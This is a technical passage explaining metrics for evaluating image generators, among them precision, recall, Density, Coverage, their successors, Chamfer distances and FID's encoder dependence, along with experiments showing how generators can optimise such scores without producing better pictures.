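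Guidance is the counterpart of truncation in current image generators. *Acceleration of Diffusion Language Model through Discrete Average Generator* (2026) reports that, on ImageNet, each increase in guidance weight from 1.5 to 5 raised precision and lowered recall. The best FID came at a weight of 3 when the model took four steps per image and at 1.5 when it took eight, because the extra steps already improved the images. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026) found a similar trade-off with another form of guidance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although precision sometimes peaked at a middle setting. Reporting only the lowest FID hides how a developer balanced precision against recall.

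### A realism score for one sample

Precision gives each generated sample a yes or a no, which is too coarse for ranking images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore defined a realism score that compares the radius of each real ball with the distance from its centre to the generated sample, and takes the largest ratio:

R(φg, Φr) = max over φr of ‖φr − NNₖ(φr, Φr)‖ / ‖φg − φr‖

The score is 1 or more exactly when the sample lies inside at least one ball. In the one-number example, the ball around each real sample has radius 1. The generated sample at 0.4 is 0.4 away from the real sample at 0, so it scores 1/0.4 = 2.5. The stray sample at 4 is 2 away from the nearest real samples, so it scores 1/2 = 0.5.

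When scoring a single image, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discard the larger half of the balls before taking the maximum. Balls in sparse regions are large, so a sample can lie inside one yet be far from any real image. This has little effect on precision because few generated samples land there, but it can make a single image's score badly wrong. The remaining balls miss some regions where real images lie, so the scores err on the strict side. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still use all the balls to compute precision.

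Among 1,000 BigGAN images per category, the highest-scoring images generally showed a clear object, while the lowest-scoring were often distorted beyond recognition. Among StyleGAN's faces, the high-scoring images had less varied backgrounds and accessories, and hats and microphones often appeared in the low-scoring ones. Keeping only the high-scoring images would therefore give better pictures but less variety.

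Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also used the score to explore a generator. They took a million random inputs whose images scored at least 1, paired them, and generated images along the line between the two inputs in each pair. They counted a path as straying if more than a quarter of its images scored below 0.9, and only 2.4% of the paths strayed. By this measure, the inputs that lead to realistic faces seem to form a region with few holes.

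### Density and Coverage

In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) also measured fidelity and diversity separately, but they found several faults in how precision and recall do this.

The first weakness is sensitivity to outliers. A real sample far from all the others has a very large ball, and a generator can gain precision by placing samples anywhere inside it. Recall is similarly sensitive to generated outliers, which are more common. When Naeem and colleagues gradually added the oddest StyleGAN images to a set of more ordinary ones, recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, even though the added images were more distorted.

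Precision and recall were also low when both sets came from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, at 0.68 and 0.67. No simple formula gives the values that a perfect generator should get, so evaluators have no principled way to choose k.

Recall was slow to fall when a generator undersampled part of the data. Naeem and colleagues built a real distribution with ten separate groups and gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Recall did not fall until that group held 90% of the generated samples.

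Their replacement for precision is Density. Let X₁ to X_N be the real points, Y₁ to Y_M the generated ones, and B(Xᵢ) the ball from Xᵢ out to its k-th nearest real neighbour:

Density = (1/(kM)) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which Yⱼ lies in B(Xᵢ)

Precision depends only on whether a generated sample is in at least one ball, while Density counts how many balls it is in. A sample near a lone outlier is in one ball, so it adds little to Density compared with a sample in a crowded region, which is in many. Density can exceed 1, which makes it hard to interpret as a proportion.

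Their replacement for recall is Coverage:

Coverage = (1/N) × the number of balls B(Xᵢ) that contain at least one Yⱼ

Recall counts the real samples that fall inside balls around generated samples, whereas Coverage counts the balls around real samples that contain at least one generated sample. *CADMA* (2026) explains that odd generated samples cannot distort balls centred on real samples, and that the evaluator needs to build these balls only once to score any number of models.

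In the one-number example, the first four generated samples are in two balls each, the one at 2.6 is in one, and the one at 4 is in none. That makes nine pairs of a generated sample and a ball containing it. With k = 1 and six generated samples, Density is 9/6 = 1.5. Three of the six balls around real samples contain a generated sample, so Coverage is 0.5.

Unlike precision and recall, the new metrics have known values for a perfect generator. For Density, a new sample from the same distribution as N real ones has a k/N chance of falling in any given ball. On average it falls in k of the N balls, and dividing by k gives an expected Density of 1. For Coverage, a real sample's ball contains no generated samples only if its k nearest neighbors, among all the other real and generated samples, are all real. With equally many real and generated samples, each of these neighbors has about an even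 chance of being real, so the expected Coverage is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Both results hold for any continuous distribution in any number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and 10,000 samples of each kind, which gives a perfect generator an expected Coverage of 0.97.

This makes Coverage easier to interpret. Vashist and colleagues scored 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a recent one-step generator, against 10,000 real ones using Inception features. The last column below uses Naeem and colleagues' formula.

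| k | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Coverage of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At every k, the model's Coverage equals that of a perfect generator to two decimal places, and its Density is slightly above 1. With this encoder, these two metrics don't distinguish the model's images from new photographs. It seems much more likely that the measurement is too insensitive to find the model's faults than that the model is nearly perfect, because the same model scored clearly lower than some others when Vashist and colleagues used a different encoder.

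Coverage also fell earlier than recall in the test with ten groups, and did so gradually as the samples moved into one of them. Recall was technically not wrong, because a group that receives few samples is still inside the support of the generated distribution. Coverage responds to the proportions as well as to the support, because more of the balls around real samples stay empty as the neglected groups get fewer generated samples. It does so only roughly, since one generated sample is enough to fill a ball.

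Density and Coverage have mostly supplemented precision and recall rather than replaced them. Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) report all four alongside a Fréchet distance in *GPIC*, a benchmark with 100 million training images. They compute these metrics on DINOv2 features against a million held-out images and also publish the scores of real images for reference.

### The date generator's precision

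The dates can serve as their own feature space, with month and day as coordinates. Let the reference set contain each of the 365 real dates once, and let k be 3. Most dates have at least three neighbours at distance 1, such as the day before, the day after and the same day of the next month, so their balls have radius 1. The balls can be larger at the edges of the calendar. For 30 January, 29 and 31 January are at distance 1, but 30 February is not in the reference set, so the third neighbour is at distance 2 and the ball has radius 2.

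The generator can produce seven impossible dates, and all of them are inside the estimated support. For example, 30 February is at distance 1 from 30 March, whose ball has radius 1, and a point on the edge counts as inside. It also lies well within the ball of 30 January. The other six are likewise at most 1 away from a real date whose ball reaches them:

| Impossible date | A real date whose ball contains it | Radius of that ball |
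|---|---|---|
| 29 February | 28 February | 1 |
| 30 February | 30 March | 1 |
| 31 February | 31 January | 2 |
| 31 April | 30 April | 1 |
| 31 June | 30 June | 1 |
| 31 September | 30 September | 1 |
| 31 November | 30 November | 1 |

The estimated precision is therefore 1.00 no matter how many dates the generator draws, while the true precision is 0.9876. Recall and Coverage are also 1.00, because a large sample from the generator includes every real date.

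Density does not reveal the problem either, because 30 February lies in five balls (those of 29, 30 and 31 January and 30 and 31 March), as many as an ordinary date such as 15 June. The realism score does a little better. With all the balls, 30 and 31 February both score 2. If we keep only the balls with the usual radius of 1, 31 February drops to 0.71 and fails, but the other six impossible dates still score exactly 1 and pass.

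The result depends on each real date appearing only once. In a long birth register, every date would recur many times, so its third-nearest neighbour would be an identical date and its ball would shrink to a single point. Precision would then be the correct 98.76%. Photographs and patient records hardly ever repeat exactly, so their balls extend beyond the samples, and an impossible instance close enough to a real one counts as real.

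## How far can precision, recall and their successors be trusted?

The impossible dates scored as real because each one lay inside a ball that reached past the real dates. Oversized balls cause most of the known errors in precision and recall, and in many of the metrics proposed to replace them. One stray sample or a very large number of features can make the balls too big.

### Outliers and copies

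In the one-number example, the real samples are at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, k is 1, and every ball has radius 1. Suppose someone adds a mistyped value of 20 to the data. Its nearest neighbour is at 8, so its ball has radius 12 and reaches from 8 to 32. A generator that put all its samples at 15 would now have a precision of 1. This gets worse with more features, because a ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power of the number of features. Multiplying the radius by 12 multiplies the volume by 144 with two features, and by about 10⁶⁹ with 64.

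Naeem and colleagues showed the effect by moving a generated set away from a real one, using samples with 64 features. Precision should fall steadily as the shift grows. With one outlier among the real samples, it began to rise again once the shift passed 0.5 in every feature, because the generated samples were entering the outlier's ball. Recall also rose when the generated set contained an outlier and the other generated samples moved away from it, because the outlier's ball grew until it covered the real data.

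Duplicates, by contrast, lower recall. Vashist and colleagues replaced more and more of a set of 50,000 real photographs with copies of the others. When 20,000 different photographs were left, recall had fallen from 0.71 to 0.49. When 10,000 were left, each present five times, recall was exactly 0, because each photograph's three nearest neighbours were its own copies and its ball therefore had a radius of zero.

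### Two nested spheres

In 2023, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed described an error that can occur without outliers. Suppose the real and generated samples lie on the surfaces of two spheres with the same centre but different radii. The surfaces share no points, so precision and recall should both be 0. With many features, however, many metrics give the right answer only when the generated sphere is the larger one, or only when it is the smaller one.

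This happens because, with many features, two random directions from the centre are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the real samples lie on a sphere of radius 1, Pythagoras's theorem puts two of them about √2 = 1.41 apart, so the balls around them are large. A generated sample on a sphere of radius 0.5 is only about √1.25 = 1.12 from a real one, so it falls inside the real balls. On a sphere of radius 2, it is about √5 = 2.24 away and falls outside. Nearest neighbours are somewhat closer than these typical distances, but the comparison still holds. Recall has the opposite problem because its balls surround the generated samples.

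| Generated sphere | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the real one | wrongly high | 0, correct | wrongly high |
| Outside the real one | 0, correct | wrongly high | 0, correct |

Recall and Coverage fail in opposite cases, so Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed take the smaller of the two and call it symmetric recall. Symmetric precision is the smaller of ordinary precision and the share of generated samples whose own balls contain a real sample. Both symmetric metrics are correct on the spheres, but because each is a minimum, it can be too low if either of its parts is too low.

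### A test with known answers

Most new metrics come with tests that show the faults of the old ones. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected these tests, added some of their own, and ran all of them on six pairs of metrics. Three of the pairs were precision and recall, Density and Coverage, and the symmetric pair. The fourth, Precision Cover and Recall Cover, counts a ball only if it contains enough samples. The fifth, probabilistic precision and recall, replaces the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability. The sixth, α-precision and β-recall, estimates each support with a single large ball around a chosen share of the data.

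The 15 checks all used artificial distributions for which the right behaviour is known. In the simplest, the real and generated sets each hold 1,000 samples from Gaussians with 1, 8 or 64 features, and the generated mean moves from far on one side of the real mean to far on the other. A metric responds correctly if its score peaks where the two distributions match and drops on both sides. It reaches the right values if its score is within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and within 0.05 of 1 at the peak. To pass on either criterion, a metric must meet it with all three numbers of features. All twelve metrics responded correctly, but only Density, Coverage, Precision Cover and Recall Cover reached the right values.

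The table counts the passes across all the checks. Each pair lists the fidelity metric first and the diversity metric second.

| Pair | Fidelity: responds correctly (of 14) | Fidelity: reaches 0 or 1 when it should (of 13) | Diversity: responds correctly (of 14) | Diversity: reaches 0 or 1 when it should (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Density and Coverage | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
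| α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Some checks matter more than others for a given use, so these counts are not a ranking. For example, the symmetric pair passes the sphere check that the others mostly fail, but it fails several much simpler ones.

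No metric responded correctly when the two sets differed greatly in one feature and matched in many others. With 1,000 features that each have a standard deviation of 1, two random samples are about √2000 = 44.7 apart. Shifting one feature by six standard deviations, enough to separate the sets almost completely on that feature, increases the distance only to about 45.1. This is a serious problem for checking validity, because a single field can make a record impossible. The α-precision and β-recall pair came closest to passing. Räisä and colleagues think this is because it uses a network trained on the real data, which can learn to make the one feature stand out.

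Every metric also failed when the two sets came from partly overlapping cubes with sides of length 1. The cubes shared 20% of their volume, so the correct precision and recall were 0.2. With 64 features, cubes that overlap this much are shifted by only 0.025 along each side, which puts their centres 0.2 apart. But with a thousand random samples in such a cube, a sample's nearest neighbour is usually more than 2 away, so the balls are far too coarse to detect the shift. The scores also kept changing as the sets grew past 1,000 samples, and many still depended on set size at around 10,000.

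The twelve metrics also failed to distinguish a continuous variable from the same variable rounded to whole numbers. This is less worrying, because most of them failed only when the rounding was very fine compared with the spread of the data.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can show whether a model is good, as opposed to which of two models is better. One reason is that the best possible score changes with the data. With 64 features, α-precision never rose much above 0.5 even for a perfect match, whereas 0.5 indicated a bad model when there were fewer features. Density is usually near 1 for a perfect match, but in some checks it reached about 200, the highest possible value with 1,000 real samples and k = 5. At that value, practically every generated sample is inside every real ball. This happened when the generated samples were bunched near the centre of the real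 ones, so a generator with almost no variety got the highest score.

Toy distributions may be unrealistic, but Räisä and colleagues argue that simple data let them isolate one property at a time and know what the score should be. They also argue that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. This second argument is plausible but not certain, since real features may never resemble two overlapping cubes. Tests on photographs support it for some of the faults, including outliers. Some checks may be badly designed or irrelevant to a particular use, but every metric failed so many that removing a few would not make any metric pass the rest.

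Räisä and colleagues agree that a metric can be useful without being perfect, and say that reviewers should not reject a new metric because it fails some checks. But they worry that real data probably combine several of these difficulties, and that one may be enough to make a score uninformative. The user therefore has to show that the chosen metric's faults don't matter for the data at hand. Comparisons between models are easier to defend than absolute scores. For example, when Vashist and colleagues removed categories from a set of real photographs, recall fell and precision stayed the same, as they should.

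### What real photographs score

Real photographs score well below 1 on precision and recall, and generated images can score higher. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Five of the generators in the same comparison scored higher on both, the best with 0.77 and 0.68. This is probably because generators favour typical images, which lie where the real balls are densest, while an unusual photograph can easily fall in a gap between them. The higher scores therefore don't show that the generated images are more realistic than photographs.

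A precision above that of real images is therefore not clearly an improvement. Dividing a model's score by the real images' score helps put it in context but doesn't remove this problem.

### Perfect scores for the wrong samples

Vashist and colleagues constructed two small sets that share no points but that no ball-based metric can distinguish. The reference set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The other set is the centre and the corners of a second pentagon, rotated by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of √5/2, or about 1.12.

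With k = 1, the ball around each reference corner has radius 1.18, the length of the pentagon's side. Each corner of the second pentagon is 0.66 from the nearest reference corner, and the centre is 1 away, so all six points of the second set lie inside the balls and precision is 1. In the second set, the ball around the centre has radius 1.12, the distance to the corners, so it contains all the reference corners and recall is 1. Coverage and both symmetric metrics are also 1, and Density is 2.5. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the second pentagon was enlarged to make the covariances equal.

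This proves that two sets can differ and still get a perfect score. But five or six points are very little evidence about a distribution, whatever the metric.

An experiment on images by Vashist and colleagues is more relevant to practice. They took 5,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and compressed each with the network that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses. They then added random noise to the compressed versions and turned them back into pictures. The damage was visible, but with k = 3 and DINOv2 features, precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, and density changed only from 1.21 to 1.18. On ImageNet pictures with Inception features, precision fell slightly, to 0.96 at the highest noise level.

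The reference set in this experiment was the undamaged originals, so every damaged picture had its own source among the real images. New photographs have no such source, and they have a precision of only about 0.75. The experiment therefore shows that the balls are wide enough to include visibly damaged pictures, and that a set of poor copies can have a higher precision than a set of new photographs.

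### What Coverage costs

The known Coverage of a perfect generator, about 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, holds for large sets of equal size. For N real samples and M generated ones, the exact value is 1 minus the chance that a real sample's k nearest neighbours are all real, which is

(N − 1)/(M + N − 1) × (N − 2)/(M + N − 2) × … × (N − k)/(M + N − k)

In this formula, each factor is about 1/2 for sets of equal size, but about 1/6 if the generated set is five times as large as the real one. For k = 1, this raises the Coverage of the same perfect generator from 0.50 to 0.83. Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

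Coverage is also too lenient. If noise that falls in no ball replaces part of a perfect generator's output, the effect on coverage is the same as drawing fewer samples, so the formula can describe it.

| Share of noise | Coverage, k = 5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.38 |

A developer who saw 0.87 would be unlikely to guess that half the samples were noise.

### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

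In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) try to make the scores readable as shares of good samples. They begin by noting that in Density, samples lying in many real balls can make up for bad ones. For example, with k = 2, two generated samples might lie in three real balls each and a third in none. Dividing the counts by k gives 3/2, 3/2 and 0, which average 1, a perfect score despite the bad sample. Clipped Density caps each sample's contribution at 1, so the average becomes (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

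It also cuts any larger ball down to the median radius. In the example with a mistyped 20, the outlier's ball shrinks from radius 12 to radius 1, and a generated sample at 15 no longer counts as real. Salvy and colleagues then divide the result by the score the real samples get when each is measured against the balls of the others, and cap the quotient at 1. However, a generated sample that resembles a rare but genuine case may now fall outside the smaller balls.

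Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each real ball, divides by k, caps the result at 1 and averages over the real samples. With k = 5 and large sets, this average is 0.75 for a perfect generator and 0.47 if half the output is noise. Salvy and colleagues calculate the expected average for each share of good samples, then use this curve to convert an observed average into the matching share. This changes 0.75 to 1 and 0.47 to 0.5.

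In their tests, which mixed real CIFAR-10 photographs with noise images or left out categories, only the clipped metrics behaved as intended every time. They also report good results on Räisä and colleagues' checks. They acknowledge that their tests are not exhaustive, that the scores depend on the encoder, and that the scores do not detect copying.

The calibration makes the scores of actual generators look easier to interpret than they are. The best generators scored about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of faces, 0.7 on bedrooms and 1.0 on ImageNet. A score of 0.4 means that the generated set scores the same as a mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise, even if none of its images look like noise. And a score of 1.0 on ImageNet can't mean that the images are as good as photographs, because people can still tell them from real ones.

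The date generator shows why. With each real date once in the reference set and k = 3, 30 and 31 February each lie in only two of the clipped balls and contribute 2/3 instead of 1, but so does 31 January, a real date. The generator's output averages 0.996 and the real dates score 0.985, so dividing the first by the second and capping the result at 1 gives the generator a perfect Clipped Density of 1.

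### Matching samples one to one

Coverage is a lenient measure partly because one generated sample can lie in many balls. In the one-number example without the outlier, suppose a generator puts one sample at 1 and five at 50. The sample at 1 lies in the balls around 0, 1 and 2, so Coverage is 3/6 even though the other five samples are far from the data.

*CADMA* proposes pairing samples instead. A real and a generated sample can be paired if the generated one lies in the real one's ball, and each sample can belong to at most one pair. Capacity-aware coverage is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real samples, which is 1/6 in the example. Ordinary Coverage is 2/6, and the difference between the two scores measures how much of the real data has too few generated samples nearby. A separate score counts the generated samples that lie in a ball but remain unpaired, which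 happens when a generator produces too much of one thing.

In four controlled tests, the capacity-aware score differed from the expected value by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.209 for ordinary Coverage. Clipped Coverage was slightly closer in one of the four. The result is also useful independent evidence for Clipped Coverage, since it comes from the developers of a competing metric.

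The pairing corrects the counting but still relies on the balls. A damaged image can still be paired with a photograph if it falls anywhere inside that photograph's ball, however far from the centre. The default of k = 70 makes the balls larger, although their radius is capped at the mean. The comparison also needs sets of equal size. So far, the evidence comes from images and artificial data.

### Measuring distances without balls

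Vashist and colleagues replace the balls with the distances themselves. Their Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated sample to its k nearest real samples, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real sample to its k nearest generated ones. Lower values are better for both. In the original one-number example, with generated samples at 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.6 and 4, Chamfer-Fidelity is 0.62 and Chamfer-Coverage is 1.63 for k = 1. Coverage is higher because the generator missed the real samples at 6, 7 and 8. For the two pentagons, the values are 0.72 and 0.66.

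Both distances increased with every step of added noise in the image experiment. They also separate some models that have similar FIDs. For example, the image generators StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92 but Chamfer-Fidelities of 76.2 and 58.0.

The main objection is that these scores have no fixed scale. Even two sets of real photographs have a distance above 0, so the positive values for the pentagons do not by themselves show that the distributions differ. Real ImageNet photographs have a Chamfer-Fidelity of about 10.6 with Inception features and 31.8 with DINOv2 features. For one generator, raising k from 1 to 100 increased Chamfer-Fidelity from 10.5 to 15.1. Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56 when Vashist and colleagues scored 50,000 real photographs instead of 10,000.

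An evaluator can deal with this by scoring held-out photographs under the same settings, but the comparison exposes another problem. Chamfer distance registers the damage to copies, yet it still places badly damaged copies closer to the real data than new photographs are. On ImageNet with k = 3, the most heavily damaged copies had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.57, while new real photographs scored 11.21. The photographs were scored against a reference set twice as large, which should have made their distances shorter.

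Chamfer-Coverage also responds weakly when categories appear in the wrong proportions. When half of the scored photographs came from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, it rose only from 10.09 to 10.26, while removing half the categories raised it to 11.23.

On the dates, Chamfer distance does better than any of the ball-based metrics. With k = 1, every real date is at distance 0 from itself in the reference set, and each impossible date is 1 away from the nearest real one. Chamfer-Fidelity is therefore 0.0124, the share of impossible dates. But this depends on having every real date in the reference set. If 14 March were missing, a generated 14 March would be 1 away from the nearest date in the set, just like 30 February.

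## Do better scores mean samples that people take for real?

No score can reflect a difference that its encoder drops. So far, the date generator's features have been the month and day numbers. If an encoder kept only the month, every distance would be zero with enough samples, and precision and recall would be perfect, because the generator gives every month its correct frequency. If an encoder instead turned each date into the number of days left in its month, real dates would never go below 0, but 31 April would become −1 and 30 February would become −2. Each value that real dates take occurs at least seven times in a year, so with k = 3 every ball would shrink to a single point, and the estimated precision would fall from 1.00 to the true 98.76%.

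Only someone who already knew the calendar would think of the second encoder. Evaluators of image generators have no rules like the calendar's to build on, and they use encoders that other people trained for other tasks.

### What the Inception features respond to

Inception-v3 learned to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories, so its features can leave out anything that doesn't help with sorting. The categories include seat belts and bow ties but no people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects FID for generated portraits. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and mapped the parts of that image to which FID was most sensitive. These parts were typically outside the face, on whatever object Inception had recognised, such as a bow tie or a graduation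 cap. They were on the animal much more often in pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several categories.

A generator could therefore improve its FID by reproducing the right mix of bow ties and seat belts. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured how far this could go without changing any images. They generated 250,000 faces, weighted them to lower the FID of the weighted set, and drew 50,000 images according to the weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. Across five image collections, the drop ranged from 42% to 72%, yet the selected images did not look clearly better. The images with the highest weights had about as many visible faults as those with the lowest. The Fréchet distance of the same selections fell by only 4% to 11% when computed on CLIP features, which come from a network that never trained on the ImageNet categories.

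Something similar can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a face generator, was trained with the help of a network that had already learned the ImageNet categories. Its FID was about the same as StyleGAN2's, but its faces were much more distorted. A Fréchet distance on CLIP features correctly favoured StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for following one model through its training, but it can mislead when evaluators compare models with different designs or training methods.

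### Comparing the scores with people

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports what was then the largest comparison of such scores with human judgement. It covered 41 generators trained on four collections of images (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, each judging whether a single picture was generated or a real one from the training set. The study measured the human error rate, which is the share of pictures that participants classified wrongly. A rate of 50% means they did no better than guessing.

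Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, had the highest human error rates on three of the four collections and tied with GANs on faces. Yet GANs often had better FIDs. On the three larger collections, none of the common metrics computed on Inception features, including FID, KID, precision and Density, correlated strongly with the human error rate.

GigaGAN, a GAN, matched the variety within ImageNet categories less well than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID. This suggests that the diffusion models' worse FID was not a fair penalty for giving up variety to gain realism. Stein and colleagues also found no sign that participants had mistaken unusual photographs for fakes.

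Changing the encoder helped much more than changing the distance. Within any one feature space, the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the models almost identically. The Fréchet distance matched human judgments far better with features from DINOv2, CLIP or MAE (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images) than with Inception features. Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2, partly because of maps like those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. In these maps, Inception often responded to a single object, CLIP to the few main objects, and MAE to textures and shapes, while DINOv2 responded to both the main objects and the structure of the whole picture.

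This is good evidence that DINOv2 is a better choice than Inception, but weaker evidence that a DINOv2 distance can replace human judges. Stein and colleagues read the maps by eye, and each collection had only 8 to 13 models. They counted a correlation of 0.5 or more as strong, but at 0.5 a metric accounts for only a quarter of the variation in error rates. Even with the better encoders, high precision did not consistently go with a high human error rate.

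The human error rate is also incomplete, because it doesn't measure variety. Participants judge one picture at a time, so a generator that could make only one excellent picture might score very well if each participant saw it once.

### When better pictures get a worse FID

Scores and people can also disagree because the generated set differs from the reference set in a way that doesn't make the pictures look fake. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from captions, with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as the reference set. When the model took 50 steps per image instead of 15, its pictures did better on ImageReward, an automatic score that predicts which images people will prefer, but their FID got worse.

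To find the cause, they split the Fréchet distance, which measures average squared movement, among perpendicular directions in the feature space. For example, if the generated mean is 0.5 too high on one axis and the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1 on another, each axis contributes 0.25 to a total distance of 0.5.

For Stable Diffusion at 50 steps, one direction out of 2,048 contributed 24% of the FID of 14.6. Lee and Kim compared it with directions they had found with CLIP for 24 photographic concepts, and saw that it ran mainly from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single clear subject. The generated pictures were simpler than COCO's. As the number of steps rose, they became simpler still, and this direction accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID.

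FID therefore detected a real mismatch, but it would be a mistake to interpret that mismatch as a loss of quality. A better encoder would not resolve this problem, because the main direction in DINOv2 features had a similar meaning.

In video, however, the encoder makes a large difference. The usual Fréchet distance for video uses I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, and it barely penalises flicker. Lee and Kim found that the appearance of individual frames contributes more to the distance than flicker does with I3D features, but that flicker contributes more with features from another network, VideoMAE-v2.

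### Training a generator on the score

Many generators already beat the FID of 1.68 that ImageNet's validation photographs get. Yang and colleagues pushed the score down much further by training directly to minimize the Fréchet distance.

The obstacle was sample size. A reliable FID takes tens of thousands of images, but it is impractical to trace the effect of every adjustment through more than about a thousand at a time. When Yang and colleagues estimated the distance from a single batch of 1,024 images, training raised the FID from 3.31 to 3.84. Their solution was to keep running statistics over many batches:

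1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real training images' features once.
2. Generate 50,000 images with a generator that is already trained, and average their features and the products of their features.
3. Generate 1,024 new images, encode them, and blend their averages into the running averages, giving the new batch a weight of 0.001.
4. Calculate the covariance from the running averages, and then the Fréchet distance to the real statistics.
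5. Work out how each of the generator's parameters affects this distance through the new batch alone, treating the older images as fixed, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it.
6. Go back to step 3.

During this stage the generator gets only the mean and covariance of the real images, not the images themselves. The FID of the same small generator fell from 3.31 to 0.81, and the largest generators reached 0.72 while producing each image in a single step. Random sets of 50,000 real training photographs scored 0.85 in the experiment by Vashist and colleagues, so these generators can hardly be distinguished from the training set by FID.

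### A ratio over six encoders

The method works with any encoder, so Yang and colleagues could train copies of the same generator on different ones and compare the results. To do this they needed a common scale. The distance between real validation images and the training set is 0.04 with MAE features and 56.87 with those of ConvNeXt-v2, another image classifier. For each encoder they therefore divided the generated images' distance by that of the validation images:

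FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

For example, before this training the small generator had a distance of 143.69 on DINOv2 features, compared with 14.19 for validation images, so its ratio was 10.13. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over six encoders: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2, which, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with text. Validation images score 1 by definition.

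| Encoder used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features gave the lowest FID but, in the judgement of Yang and colleagues, not the best pictures. The generators trained on the newer encoders produced better-formed objects, although their FIDs were worse than before training. This fits the earlier findings about Inception. Training on its features removes the errors that show up in them but does little to correct the others.

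The ratio is easier to interpret than a raw distance, but Yang and colleagues go too far when they say that a ratio of 2 means the images are perceptually twice as far from the training set as validation images. The Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means about 1.4 times as far in the feature space, and there is no fixed conversion from distance in that space to perceived difference. The average also depends heavily on the encoders with the largest ratios. For the original generator, the ratio was 31.03 with SigLIP2, 23.30 with CLIP and 1.98 with Inception.

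Yang and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge the images. Participants saw two anonymous grids of nine images from the same ImageNet category and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or called a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The 17 participants cast 2,929 valid votes. They preferred the generators trained with the Fréchet loss to the original versions in all three families tested, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator, whose FID was 0.77.

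The test supports the method and shows that generated images can have a lower FID than real photographs without looking as real. However, all the newly trained generators in the test had used SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, and the panel never compared them with generators trained on Inception alone. The claim that the lowest FID did not go with the best pictures therefore rests on FDr⁶ and the researchers' own inspection. The panel was also small, with only seventeen people.

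### When the score becomes the target

The same team also showed that a generator can score well while producing poor images. They raised the training speed a hundredfold and optimised Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, which is higher when Inception sorts images confidently into many different categories. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and a respectable FID of 2.09. But its pictures had obvious faults and unnatural colours, and its FDr⁶ rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

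Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem "Fréchet hacking". In one experiment, they left a generator unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to its images, optimizing only for lower FID. The noise was clearly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In another, they trained a generator on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the ratio for Inception improved by a further 29.4%, while the ratio for CLIP got 8.5% worse.

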